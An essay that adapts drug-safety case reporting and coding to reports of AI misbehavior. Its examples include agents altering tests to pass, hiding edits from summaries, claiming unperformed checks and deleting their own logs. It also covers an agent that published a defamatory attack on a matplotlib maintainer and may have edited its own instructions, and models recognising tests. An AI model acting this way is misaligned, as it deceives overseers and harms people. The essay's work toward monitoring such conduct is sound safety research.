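### A draft query for concealment from an overseer

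Concealment is a good candidate for an AI query because it can appear under many terms. Here it means conduct by a model that keeps a user, developer or monitoring system from learning what the model did. The definition doesn't require proof of intent.

| Category | Sketched terms |
|---|---|
| A: narrow | Record of own actions deleted or altered; Monitoring disabled; Plan to hide conduct stated in reasoning |
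| B: broad, acts an overseer would object to | Test altered to pass; Access restriction bypassed; Required approval skipped |
| C: broad, gaps in the model's account | Action omitted from summary; Unfinished work reported as finished; Check reported but not performed |

A report qualifies if it has either an A term or both a B term and a C term from the same task. Without the same-task condition, the query would also pair terms from different tasks, which is the same kind of mistake as with the cough and the rash.

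Suppose a coding agent can't get a payment test to pass, so it changes the test's expected value and tells the user only that it fixed a rounding error. The person coding the report enters "Test altered to pass" and "Action omitted from summary." The report has no narrow term, but a query for both of these terms together retrieves it. Google's silent reward hacks have the same two parts.

A second agent claims to have checked 40 customer files after opening 12. Its report is coded only as "Check reported but not performed," so a broad search finds it but the combination rule misses it. The miss matters because the false claim hid from the user what the agent had skipped. But false claims about finished work are common, and including all of them could make the rarer cases hard to find, as hives did in the anaphylaxis test. An analyst with time to read more reports should use the broad search.

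The third agent is told to free disk space and deletes a folder of old logs, which happens to include its own session log. The coder enters "Record of own actions deleted or altered," and even the narrow search retrieves the report. A reviewer who reads the verbatim text would probably rule out concealment. CIOMS expects this kind of manual review after every SMQ search.

No query can find concealment that went unreported because it succeeded. The counts would include only the attempts that someone noticed, so they could rise with better monitoring.

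### Cases whose true status is known

Validating the draft query would require a set of reports that reviewers had already classified, including some that the query misses. Two people could read each report and its logs independently, apply the written definition, and settle their disagreements before anyone ran the query.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports involve concealment, and the query retrieves 160 reports, 80 of them real cases. Its precision (the share of retrieved reports that are real cases) is 50%, and its recall (the share of real cases it retrieves) is 80%. Reviewers who read only the 160 reports could calculate the precision but not the recall, because they wouldn't see the 20 missed cases. A random sample of 500 from the remaining reports would contain about one missed case, so the reviewers would need a very large sample or another way to find likely misses.

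Researchers could also plant cases by instructing models to hide something, so they would know for certain which cases involved concealment. But reports about these cases might read differently from reports of spontaneous misbehavior, so planted cases would be a useful first test of the query but weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary use.

The definition may also need revising. The *Anaphylaxis V2.0 Case Definition Companion Guide* (2022), from the vaccine-safety project SPEAC, accompanied a new definition of anaphylaxis, written because the 2007 version had classed too many allergic events as anaphylaxis. Such a revision changes which retrieved cases count as correct, so a query's accuracy figures should be reported with the version of the definition used.

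### Searching the text with a language model

A language model can read the reports themselves, so lists of terms may no longer be needed. *Performance of the SafeTerm AI-Based MedDRA Query System Against Standardised MedDRA Queries* (Vandenhende, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) tested a more limited form of automation. SafeTerm turns medical terms into vectors, compares them with the name of a condition and keeps the terms above a similarity threshold. The study compared the resulting lists with all 110 top-level SMQs. It measured recall, the share of an SMQ's terms that SafeTerm found, and precision, the share of SafeTerm's terms that were in the SMQ.

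| Similarity threshold | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 94% | 4% |
| 0.60 | 76% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 48% | 39% |
| 0.80 | 21% | 72% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 89% |

When the software chose its own threshold, recall averaged 58% and precision 29%. High recall and high precision appear at opposite ends of the table, and in the middle the system misses about half of the experts' terms. The table therefore doesn't support the claim by Vandenhende and colleagues, who work for the company that offers SafeTerm, that the performance is "comparable to expert-defined query lists." The system could still be useful for suggesting terms to a human reviewer, and some of its extra terms may be good ones that the experts left out.

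These results provide little evidence about how a current language model would perform if it read whole reports. Such a model could notice that an agent's summary left out the edited test, even if the coder had entered only "Test altered to pass." It could recognize that the deleted logs were part of a cleanup, and search old reports for a behavior that had no term when those reports came in. It would probably be much better than the draft query at finding individual cases of concealment. It could also help reviewers find the missed cases they need for a reference set.

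Searches are hard to compare when their wording differs. One developer might ask a model for "reports where the AI hid something" and find 400, while another asks for "deliberate deception of the user" and finds 90 in a collection of the same size. Readers might conclude that the first developer's models conceal things four times as often, but the wording could account for the whole difference. Even SafeTerm, which always gives the same output for the same input, was sensitive to wording. It scored badly on two SMQs because their names weren't valid Preferred Terms, and the results improved markedly once the researchers substituted valid ones.

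Fixed lists can also give different counts. The FDA's pancreatitis query includes alcoholic and viral pancreatitis, while the SMQ for acute pancreatitis excludes them. But anyone can see why the counts differ by comparing the two lists. To find out why two prompts give different counts, an analyst would have to run both on the same reports and read the cases they classify differently.

A shared prompt would restore much of the comparability if its maintainers published the exact wording, the definition, the model version and the results on a common reference set. CIOMS requires anyone who alters an SMQ to describe it as a modified query rather than an SMQ, and the same rule could apply to prompts.

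The coded query would still be worth keeping alongside the prompt. It will return the same results on the same coded data years later, when the language model may no longer be available. Developers could also run it on their own reports and share only the counts, without letting competitors read their users' conversations.

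## What makes a drug case report valid

A query can search only the reports that somebody has accepted into the database. In drug safety the standard record is the individual case safety report, which describes a suspected reaction in one patient. Regulators accept it only if it has four things:

- an identifiable reporter
- an identifiable patient
- at least one suspect product
- at least one adverse event

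ICH set these criteria in its E2D guideline. The European Medicines Agency published the current revision as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and it took effect in the EU on March 18, 2026. A companion standard, E2B, defines each field of the electronic form. ICH published its third revision, E2B(R3), in 2013, and the EU has accepted only that version since June 2022, according to a training module from ICH (2026). In the United States, FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) requires companies that send reports directly from their own databases to use E2B(R3) from October 1, 2026, six months later than the FDA first planned. Companies without such a system can still type reports into a web form.

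### Identifiable people and products

A patient counts as identifiable, even without a name, if there is evidence that a specific person exists. One detail is enough, such as an age, a sex, initials, a hospital number or a description like "an elderly patient." A reporter counts as identifiable with a name, part of an address or a qualification such as "pharmacist," and can remain anonymous if the company knows that a real person made the report. The patient and the reporter can be the same person.

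A letter stating that twenty patients felt dizzy is not a valid report, because nobody can connect the dizziness to any one of them. A social media username is not enough either, unless something else shows that there is a person behind it. The reporter must also have experienced the event or know about it first-hand. According to EMA, these rules help to avoid duplicates, confirm that reports are authentic and make follow-up questions possible.

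A report doesn't have to identify the exact product at first. If a journal article names only an active substance, each company that sells the substance must presume the product was its own unless details such as the country or batch number rule that out. Without this rule, every manufacturer could assume that the drug was a competitor's.

A report that lacks one of the four items is still a "case," and the company must try to obtain the missing item. If the reaction is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of the day any of its staff or contractors had all four items. A company could therefore delay the deadline by never asking for the patient's age. To prevent this, the guideline requires "due diligence" and a record of every attempt at follow-up.

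The patient criterion has one exception. Some countries ask for a report even when a pharmacist notices a wrong dose before anyone takes it, and ICH does not require a patient for those reports.

### Why suspicion is enough

If a doctor reports a rash unprompted, ICH treats the drug as suspected even if the doctor gives no opinion on the cause. EMA's question-and-answer document *ICH guideline E2B (R3)* (2017) describes the causal link in such reports as suspected but not established, and adds that "possible" has no universally accepted definition.

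For reports that a company collects systematically, for example in a study or a patient support program, either the reporter or the company must also judge that a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. This extra requirement makes sense because a study may record every illness its participants have, whereas a doctor who writes in unprompted has usually already noticed something odd.

A doctor with one patient can seldom establish that a drug caused a reaction. A system that required proof would receive few reports and receive them late. Without that requirement, many of the reports in the database describe coincidences, so the number of reports about a drug is not the number of people it harmed.

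### The fields that make reports comparable

The form's verbatim field holds up to 250 characters of the reporter's words in the original language, and separate fields hold a translation and the MedDRA code. The sender's diagnosis and comments have their own fields, so a company can disagree with a doctor without overwriting what the doctor wrote. Reporters can also highlight their main concern. In an example from ICH (2013), a reporter describes a flu-like syndrome with fever, chills, sneezing, muscle pain and headache, and the syndrome is the highlighted term.

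Senders can give dates as precisely as they know them, from a year down to a second. They may leave the start or end date of a reaction blank, and should infer a date only if they have a clinical reason and explain it in the narrative. The outcome field records how the patient was at the last observation, so a sender can later change "not recovered" to "recovered".

For many fields, the sender can also enter a code for why information is missing. The FDA's copy of the E2B(R3) implementation guide distinguishes "unknown," "asked but unknown," "not asked," "not applicable" and "masked." "Masked" means that the sender has the information but is withholding it, for instance for privacy. If 500 reports omit the reporter's telephone number, an analyst can use these codes to tell whether nobody asked for it or the law forbade sharing it.

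An adverse event is serious if it results in death, is life-threatening, puts the patient in hospital or prolongs a stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. A sixth criterion covers other medically important events, such as convulsions treated in an emergency room. "Life-threatening" means that the patient was in danger of dying at the time, not that a worse version of the reaction could have killed someone. A very painful headache that meets none of these criteria is not serious.

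E2B(R3) applies the criteria to each event, while the previous version applied them to the whole case. If a patient had nausea and liver failure, the liver failure no longer makes the nausea count as serious. But according to the EMA answers, senders enter the same "no information" code both for events that aren't serious and for events whose seriousness they don't know. An optional field can resolve the ambiguity, but only if the sender fills it in.

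### One case number and many versions

The first electronic report of a case receives a worldwide number made up of a country code, an organization and a serial number, such as FR-companyname-12345. Anyone who forwards the report adds their own number but must never change the original number. Each version has a creation time, exact to the second, that identifies the latest version.

If a company reports a serious reaction and then learns that it wasn't serious, it sends an update under the same case number instead of withdrawing the case. E2B(R3) introduced amendments, which a company can use to correct a code after an internal review. Withdrawal, which ICH calls nullification, is for cases that turn out to be entirely wrong.

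The shared number doesn't prevent duplicates, because two people can report the same reaction independently. Suppose a patient reports a liver injury, and her doctor reports it to both the manufacturer and the regulator. A journal then publishes the case, and two other companies that sell the same substance report it after reading the article. The database now has five reports of the same injury, and an analyst could mistake them for a pattern.

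To find duplicates, EMA advises looking for similar reports while allowing for differences between reporters' accounts. The form has fields for other case numbers that organizations use for the same case, and once someone finds a match, the sender can nullify the surplus reports. A separate field links reports that are related but not duplicates, such as those of a mother and child who both had reactions.

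### How complete valid reports are

A valid report can contain very little information. "A pharmacist reports a rash in a woman taking drug X" meets all four criteria without a date, a dose or an outcome. According to the implementation guide, most reports are likely to have a number of unknown fields.

The center in Uppsala that runs the World Health Organization's database rates the completeness of each report with a score called vigiGrade. The score starts at 1 and falls for each missing item, such as the patient's age or the outcome. It falls most when the report doesn't say how long after taking the drug the reaction began. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist, who introduced the score in 2014, found that only about 13% of reports from 2007 to early 2012 scored above 0.8, their threshold for a well-documented report. Admitting only those would have excluded about seven in eight reports, so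 it is better to accept incomplete reports and let analysts start with the well-documented ones.

### The four criteria applied to AI

**Reporter.** Users, a developer's automated monitors and models that review transcripts can all report what an AI model did. ICH's requirement that the reporter be a real person would exclude too many of these reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Not all of those incidents were misbehavior, but the figures suggest that a rule requiring a human witness could miss many cases. A monitor should qualify if the report gives its name and version, points to the log entry that triggered it and names an organization that will answer questions. The same conditions should apply to a reviewing model, since it could misread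 a transcript or invent an incident.

Sidhu and colleagues' template for AI incident reports requires the reporter's first name and surname. This requirement is stricter than the one in drug-safety reporting and would probably deter employees who fear for their jobs. The body receiving the report could know that the reporter exists and still withhold the name.

**Patient.** The most natural counterpart to the patient in an AI misbehavior report is an affected person. But much misbehavior affects nobody, as with the reward hacks in Google's training run, and one deleted database may affect thousands of people. A transcript is another candidate. It is easy to store and search, but it is evidence of what happened, and people can copy it, shorten it or paste together parts of several transcripts.

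The session is the best of the three, if it means one run of a model or agent from the assignment of a task to its end. It can serve the same purposes as the patient does for ICH, because a session number exposes duplicate reports, shows that the event took place and lets the developer find it. The definition will fit poorly when a long task passes between several agents, but the form could link their sessions as the drug form links mother and child. The form should also have an optional field for the affected person.

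**Product.** The report needs the exact model version and configuration. Two versions under one name may behave differently, as can the same version with different tools, permissions, system instructions or safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues require the model's name and version but make the configuration optional.

Many users don't know which model version they used, and some apps switch models without telling them. The product's name and the time of use should be enough if the developer or the company running the app can look up the rest. Whichever of them can do so should have to supply it, much as a drug manufacturer has to presume that a product reported without a brand name is its own.

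The **event**, like the dictionary terms sketched earlier, should be an observable act such as "it deleted the folder," not a judgment such as "it was deceptive." Sidhu and colleagues likewise ask for observable behavior without causal explanations in their template.

Drug and AI reports also differ in what is uncertain. In a drug report, a reaction such as a rash is usually plain to see, and the doubt is about whether the drug caused it. In an AI report, the log may clearly show that the model deleted a folder, but it may be unclear whether anyone wanted the folder deleted. An AI report therefore needs a fifth item, the instruction or rule that the act seems to have broken. The reporter should only have to suspect that the act broke it, not prove it.

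| Item | Enough to pass | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A person with first-hand knowledge, or a named monitor or model whose operator will answer questions | A username alone |
| Session | A session number, or an account with a date and approximate time | "Hundreds of users" |
| Model | Exact version and configuration, or details from which the operator can look them up | "The AI" |
| Act | Something the model did or wrote | "It was deceptive" |
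| Intention | An instruction, or a rule of the user or developer, that the act seems to have broken | No indication of what anyone wanted |

The form should also require the type of report, as E2B does, so that readers can distinguish incidents in ordinary use from those in tests or deliberate provocation. Cause, harm and seriousness can be added later.

### Two invented reports

A bookkeeper writes to the maker of an accounting app: "On March 12, around three, I asked your assistant to reconcile February and leave January alone. It told me February balanced. Today I found that it had changed two January entries."

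This report is valid. The bookkeeper has first-hand knowledge, the account and time identify the session, and the app's maker can look up the model and its configuration. The changed entries are an observed act, and the instruction to leave January alone shows what was intended. Nobody has shown why the model made the change or whether it cost the firm any money. If the log later shows that a colleague approved the change during the session, the app's maker should nullify the report and state the reason. If the log shows that the model changed three entries, the maker should send a new version of the report under the same number.

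The other report comes from a named engineer at a software company, who gives the exact model version and configuration and writes, "Last month our coding agents switched off failing tests in about twenty projects, although their instructions forbade it."

This report is invalid, even though it is more alarming and probably more reliable than the bookkeeper's. Like the letter about twenty dizzy patients, it has everything except an identifiable case, which here means a session. The receiver should ask for the logs. If the engineer can find three of them, those three sessions can be entered in the database as valid reports, and the other seventeen or so remain uncounted.

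Receivers should not ignore the engineer in the meantime. ICH has a separate route for important safety findings that don't qualify as case reports, such as a worrying result from an animal study. Companies must send these findings to regulators as soon as possible. An AI reporting system needs a similar route for aggregate findings, including rates from training runs. Receivers should store these findings separately from case reports so that nobody adds a percentage to a count of cases.

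### Duplicates among copies of a model

In drug safety, two reports with the same age, drug, dates and reaction probably concern the same patient. This kind of inference is less reliable for AI models. A developer can run a thousand copies of an agent on the same task, and many may produce nearly identical logs. Each run is a separate event, so an analyst who merged them would undercount. But a user, the company running the app and the developer's monitor may describe one session in quite different words. Session numbers would help with both problems if every party could see them.

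Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body assign an ID to the initial report, which later reports cite. This works when only one body receives reports. If a user reports to a regulator and the developer reports to a public database, the two bodies will assign different IDs. ICH's rule is better here because the first electronic sender creates the number and everyone else keeps it. Neither rule links two independent first reports, so both reports should include the session number.

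### Transcripts that only the developer holds

A doctor who reports a drug reaction usually has the patient's records, and the manufacturer has to ask for them. With AI, the developer often has the best evidence. The user may see only the final answer, while the developer also has the tool calls, written reasoning and exact configuration. If a valid report required a full transcript, developers could decide which complaints about their own models counted. A user's first-hand account should therefore be enough, as a patient's is in drug reporting.

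Sending every transcript to a shared database would be a bad solution because transcripts may contain medical questions, trade secrets or messages from people who never used the model. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting less personal data makes it harder to trace what happened, and that attackers can sometimes identify people even after their names are removed.

On the drug form, the sender lists the documents it holds, such as hospital records or X-rays, whether or not it forwards them. The sender can also mask every detail about the patient without making the report invalid, although the implementation guide warns that revealing the existence of hidden information can itself breach confidentiality. An AI developer could likewise send the session number, a short description of the act and a list of the logs it holds, with the user's text masked.

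The developer would also have to keep those logs. It should suspend routine deletion of the session's data once a report is filed, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the transcript, sent with the report, would reveal later changes. Someone outside the company must be able to inspect the original when the user and the developer disagree. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends an independent investigative agency to uncover facts that are not apparent when a report comes in. Without one, if the developer answered the bookkeeper's complaint by saying its log showed nothing wrong, nobody outside the company could check.

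## Suspect, concomitant and interacting drugs as a way to record possible causes

A patient who develops a rash may be taking five drugs, and the reporting doctor may suspect only one. E2B(R3) has a separate block for each drug, and the sender gives each drug one of the four roles that ICH defines in its implementation guide.

| Role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The reporter thinks the drug may have contributed | A single dose of an antibiotic, a week before diarrhea began |
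| Concomitant | The patient was taking the drug at the time, but the reporter doesn't suspect it | A blood pressure tablet taken for years |
| Interacting | The reporter suspects the drug acted together with another drug, a food or alcohol | Two sedatives taken on the same evening |
| Not administered | The patient should have received the drug but didn't | The prescribed drug, when the pharmacist handed over a different one |

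Evaluators treat all interacting drugs as suspects. In the pharmacist's case, the suspect is the drug the patient actually took, and the mix-up gets its own event code. Senders leave out drugs given to treat the reaction, because otherwise antihistamines would appear beside hives in thousands of reports and start to look like a cause.

The person who first reported the case determines whether a drug is listed as suspect, concomitant or interacting, and the sender of the report chooses only if that person gave no indication. A manufacturer that believes its drug didn't cause the reaction therefore can't relabel the drug as concomitant, but it can record its disagreement elsewhere on the form.

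### Room for several opinions

That place is a grid that pairs each suspect drug with each event. For every pair, the form can hold any number of judgments, each with its source and method. ICH illustrates this with a patient who had three events after taking one drug:

| Event | Reporter, by overall impression | Company, by algorithm | Company, by Bayesian calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Related | Possibly related | 0.76 |
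| 2 | Not related | Possibly related | 0.48 |
| 3 | No judgment | Unlikely related | 0.22 |

The reporter and the company disagree about event 2, and the report records both opinions. ICH does not prescribe a method or vocabulary for these judgments, and EMA leaves companies and receivers to define their own, so one company's "possibly related" may mean something different from another's. Because the form records the method, an analyst can at least avoid mixing judgments made with different methods.

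### Stopping the drug and giving it again

If an adverse event stops after the patient stops taking a drug, doctors call this a positive dechallenge. On the form, it appears as a combination of two fields, the action taken with the drug and the outcome of the event. It is fairly weak evidence that the drug caused the event, because the event might have stopped anyway, as many rashes do.

Rechallenge means giving the drug again, and it is positive if the event returns. This is much stronger evidence, but doctors rarely do it on purpose after a dangerous reaction. The form has a field for whether the event recurred. However, each drug block has room for only one action, so when a patient stops and restarts a drug, the receiver has to work out from the dosage dates which course came before the reaction.

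*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) turned this reasoning into ten scored questions. In an invented case, a woman with a throat infection starts an antibiotic on Monday and has hives on Wednesday. Her doctor sees the hives and stops the drug, and they are gone by Friday.

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | Yes | +1 |
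| Did it appear after the drug was given? | Yes | +2 |
| Did it improve when the drug was stopped? | Yes | +1 |
| Did it return when the drug was given again? | Not tried | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes, the infection | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | Not tried | 0 |
| Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | Not measured | 0 |
| Did it change in severity with the dose? | Not tried | 0 |
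| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | No | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | Yes, the doctor saw it | +1 |

The total is 4. A score of 9 or more means "definite," 5 to 8 "probable," 1 to 4 "possible," and 0 or less "doubtful," so the antibiotic is a possible cause. The categories that the World Health Organization and its Uppsala center use give the same answer without points, because a link is "possible" when the timing is reasonable but the patient's illness could also explain the event.

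The score depends heavily on the infection. If the assessor answers "don't know" to the question about other causes, the score is 5, or "probable." If a doctor could rule out the infection, the score would be 7, and a positive rechallenge would then raise it to 9.

Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions using only the definitions of the four categories. Agreement between raters ranged from 38% to 63%, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.40. When the same people scored the cases weeks later with the ten questions, agreement ranged from 83% to 92%, with kappas of 0.69 to 0.86. The improvement is large, but the scale's inventors ran the test, and raters who agree can still be wrong, as with MedDRA coding.

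### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh gave his account on February 12 in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

Some of that account describes things he could see directly. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to stand behind each contribution, so closing the agent's proposal was routine. The agent's post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, used his record of contributions and personal information from the web, and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the case the same day, also describes the agent answering the rejection with a link to its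 post. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), the post appeared 30 to 40 minutes after the rejection, and the agent apologized later that day.

Shambaugh could only infer the cause. He didn't know who owned the agent or which model it used, but he thought it "more than likely" that no human had told it to do this, because people often leave agents built on OpenClaw, a free program for running them, to work unattended. In the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he considered two explanations, that a person ordered the post or that the behavior came from the agent's "soul" file, a description of its personality that both the owner and the agent can edit. He saw little practical difference between them, and there may be little for the person attacked. But the difference is crucial for a report on spontaneous misbehavior, because an order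 from the owner would make this misuse.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The owner had switched between models from several providers so no single company could see everything the agent did. Scheduled jobs prompted the agent to check for mentions of itself on the code-sharing site GitHub, look for projects and submit code. The owner's own messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want."

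The owner denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and released the agent's personality file. The file contained the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. It also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole," which is the clearest evidence that the attack went against the owner's intentions.

These disclosures deserve some caution, because the anonymous owner had good reason to play down their own part. Still, Shambaugh believed the owner's claim that the post was unplanned, according to The Decoder. The owner could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the file's lines, including the one about not standing down, so the agent may have written part of its own instructions.

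### Roles for the parts of an agent

On February 12, Shambaugh could have named only "an OpenClaw agent" as the suspect. A new version of the same report would add the owner's disclosure and list the agent's parts separately. The roles below are a proposal based on both accounts.

| Component | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model (one of several, not identified) | Interacting | It wrote the attack, but another model might have refused |
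| System prompt (the personality file) | Interacting | It encouraged confrontation, but did not ask for an attack |
| Memory | Suspect | The agent may have added lines to the personality file |
| User's instructions | Suspect | "Respond how you want" gave it wide discretion |
| Agent software (OpenClaw) | Concomitant | It ran the agent unattended and allowed it to edit the file |
| Tools (web access, GitHub, blog) | Concomitant | The agent used them to research and publish the post |

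"Concomitant" fits the last two rows badly because the agent could not have published anything without its tools, whereas the woman would have had hives even without her blood pressure tablet. But necessity alone should not make a component a suspect, because web access would then be a suspect in almost every report about an agent that works online. An AI form needs another role, perhaps "enabling," for parts that made the conduct possible without encouraging it.

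The role "not administered" would be useful for recording missing safeguards. Anthropic's four intrusions happened in tests that ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and a form that listed only the components present would not show that they were missing.

An AI report could use the grid of judgments too. The attack and the invented details are separate events, and the personality file explains the first better than the second, since models also invent details under ordinary instructions. Shambaugh, the owner and the model's developer could each enter an opinion on both. If ICH's rule about roles also applied, a developer could argue that its model was not to blame but could not change the model's role from suspect to concomitant. Aviation reporting goes further and uses different codes for what happened and for what explains it.

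### Rechallenge for a model

Shutting down an agent is a poor dechallenge because it stops everything the agent does, so it can't show which factor caused the misbehavior. A doctor who stopped all five of a patient's drugs at once would have the same problem. In the matplotlib case, the owner left the agent running for six days after the post. The owner says that when the agent reported negative feedback, they replied, "You should act more professional." The agent apologized, but it is unclear whether it did so after that message, and the public criticism could also have prompted the apology.

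A rechallenge would be much more informative. An investigator could take the transcript up to Shambaugh's rejection, restore the same model, file and tools inside a closed copy of the web, and let the agent continue without putting anyone at risk. The investigator could also run hundreds of copies from the same point. These runs would not affect one another, whereas a patient's first reaction to a drug may change the next one.

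One run would prove little, because a model's output can vary even when its input is identical. If the model attacks the maintainer in 1% of runs, 100 runs will contain no attack about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The investigator would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A report should therefore give the number of runs and the number of attacks, rather than the yes or no used on the drug form.

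The repeated runs would show how often the attack happens but not which component is responsible. For that, the investigator has to change one component at a time. Here are invented results for two models and two personality files, with 200 runs of each combination:

| | Owner's file | OpenClaw's default file |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 attacks | 2 attacks |
| Model B | 1 attack | 0 attacks |

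Replacing the owner's file prevents 22 of Model A's 24 attacks, and replacing the model prevents 23. If each component were blamed for the attacks that replacing it prevents, the two would account for 45 attacks when only 24 occurred, so the blame can't sensibly be split into percentages. "Interacting" describes the result correctly. An investigator who tested only the model or only the file would have blamed that component for nearly all the attacks.

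Changing the file halfway through a transcript leaves the agent's earlier messages, written under the old file, for the model to read and imitate, much as a drug can stay in the blood after the last tablet. Restarting the task avoids this, but the agent may then never reach the same dispute.

The model may also recognize the test, which makes a negative rechallenge less reassuring than it looks. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts this among the main weaknesses of experiments on scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't share. The matplotlib story was widely reported, so newer models may have been trained on accounts of it, and an investigator should at least change the names.

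Sometimes the original model is no longer available. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US government imposed export controls on them, as Techdirt reported. That shutdown was temporary, but a company can also retire a hosted model permanently or alter it without changing its name. But if a model's weights are downloadable, anyone who keeps a copy can run it years later. For MJ Rathbun, an exact rechallenge would first require the owner's logs to show which of the rotating models wrote the post.

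### A fixed substance and a changing assembly

This approach comes from drug safety, where the suspected product stays the same. An antibiotic tablet has the same active substance in Lisbon and Osaka, this year and next. The parts of an AI product change separately. The developer updates the model, the company running the app rewrites the system prompt, users connect new tools, and the memory grows with every session. Reports about one AI product may therefore each describe a different combination of parts. "MJ Rathbun", for example, used more than one model, and its personality file could change without its owner noticing.

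Listing the components answers much of this objection. Analysts could gather all reports that involve a particular model or agent program, regardless of what it was combined with. Drug safety has a milder version of the same problem, because vaccines and biological medicines can differ between batches, and ICH considers the batch number particularly important for them. The model version and configuration would serve the same purpose in an AI report, provided that they came with a saved copy of the prompt and memory from the time of the event.

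But the roles don't help much with parts that are nearly unique. Few other agents will have had the same personality file as MJ Rathbun, so there may never be a second report to compare. Analysts could group these files by content, such as those that tell an agent not to back down, but they would then need a vocabulary for prompts as well as behavior. Pooling reports is also less informative when parts interact. In the invented results above, Model A is fairly harmless with the default file, so its overall record would depend mostly on how many owners had written a more aggressive one.

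The components also have to be distinguishable. According to the personality file, the agent's files were its memory, so the same text could count as system prompt or memory depending on who wrote each line. A log of edits would show who did. An unannounced change to a hosted model is harder to handle, because only the provider can date it, and until it does, reports from before and after the change will carry the same version name.

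## Reports from patients and reports from AI users

Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer in the matplotlib case, is a programmer and could read the agent's public activity. Most AI users have neither his training nor a similar record to read. Drug safety had a similar problem with patients, who know how they feel but often can't tell whether a drug is the cause.

### Forty years without patients

The UK set up its reporting system, the Yellow Card scheme, in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. For about four decades, the scheme relied on reports from health professionals and drug companies. Skeptics expected patients to blame medicines for the symptoms of their illness, describe reactions too vaguely to code, and bury serious reports under trivial ones. The Netherlands began accepting patients' reports in 2003 and the UK in 2005. Since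 July 2012, EU law has required every member state to record the suspected reactions that patients report.

Patients, carers, professionals and companies can now file a Yellow Card, according to *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*, a study based on Yellow Card data. The UK regulator publishes the reports for each drug and shows what type of reporter sent them.

ICH's electronic form has a field for the reporter's qualification. The sender chooses physician, pharmacist, other health professional, lawyer, or "consumer or other non health professional." Another field shows whether a health professional later confirmed a consumer's report. Some authorities used to say that companies didn't have to pass on a consumer's report until it was confirmed, but ICH's guideline treats it as a spontaneous report either way.

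E2B(R3) has a separate confirmation field for each event. Suppose a woman reports a rash and "liver trouble" after starting a new drug. Her doctor has seen the rash but has no blood test. The sender can mark the rash as confirmed and leave the liver problem unconfirmed. An analyst can then count both events or only the rash.

### What patients add

*Adverse drug reaction reporting in the UK* compared Yellow Cards from patients and professionals in the scheme's first two years of patient reporting, from October 2005 to September 2007. Patients sent 19.8% of the 26,129 reports. They listed a median of three suspected reactions per report, compared with two for professionals. Patients were also more likely to name more than one suspect drug, which they did in 16.1% of their reports.

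A longer list of symptoms may be more complete, or it may include some that a doctor would have ruled out, and the comparison can't show which. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance*, a review of this literature, notes that the share of serious reports was similar in both groups, which counts against the fear that patients would send trivial reports. Patients also gave more detailed descriptions.

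The fullest British evaluation, *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, combined an analysis of the reports with a literature review, qualitative work and questionnaire surveys. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011) concluded that patients add information about different drugs and reactions, and about how a reaction affected their lives. The effect on patients' lives is easily lost in coding, because "Dizziness" is the same Preferred Term for someone who sat down for a minute and someone who no longer dares to drive. June Raine, the regulator's director of vigilance, said in a University of Nottingham announcement that the results confirmed the agency's own experience.

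Rolfes and colleagues, at the Dutch national pharmacovigilance center Lareb, also found that patients reported more reactions than professionals and described them more fully, according to the review *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*. A Dutch comparison found that patients and physicians reported on similar types of drugs, while the British evaluation found differences. Some of this disagreement could come from how finely each study grouped the drugs. In Denmark, as in the UK, patients and professionals reported problems in different parts of the body.

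The same review cites an estimate by Prakasam and colleagues that 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports. A missing reaction may be a well-known side effect that doctors no longer report rather than a new danger, but a database open only to professionals would have no record of it.

Pooling can also reveal a pattern that neither group's reports would show alone. Suppose an analyst looks at every drug and reaction that appear together in at least three reports. Two doctors report nightmares with a new drug, and two patients report "horrible dreams." The drug and reaction reach the threshold only if the reports are pooled and the coders choose the same term for both descriptions. They might not, because MedDRA has separate Preferred Terms for "Nightmare" and "Abnormal dreams." Someone can check the coders' choice against the patients'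 own words.

### 698 incidents from 3.4 million posts

AI users have no widely used equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme. The closest counterpart is a collection of posts from the social network X in which people showed an AI model behaving badly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a research organization in London, found the posts by searching X; the users had not filed them as reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the method in the study of scheming cited earlier.

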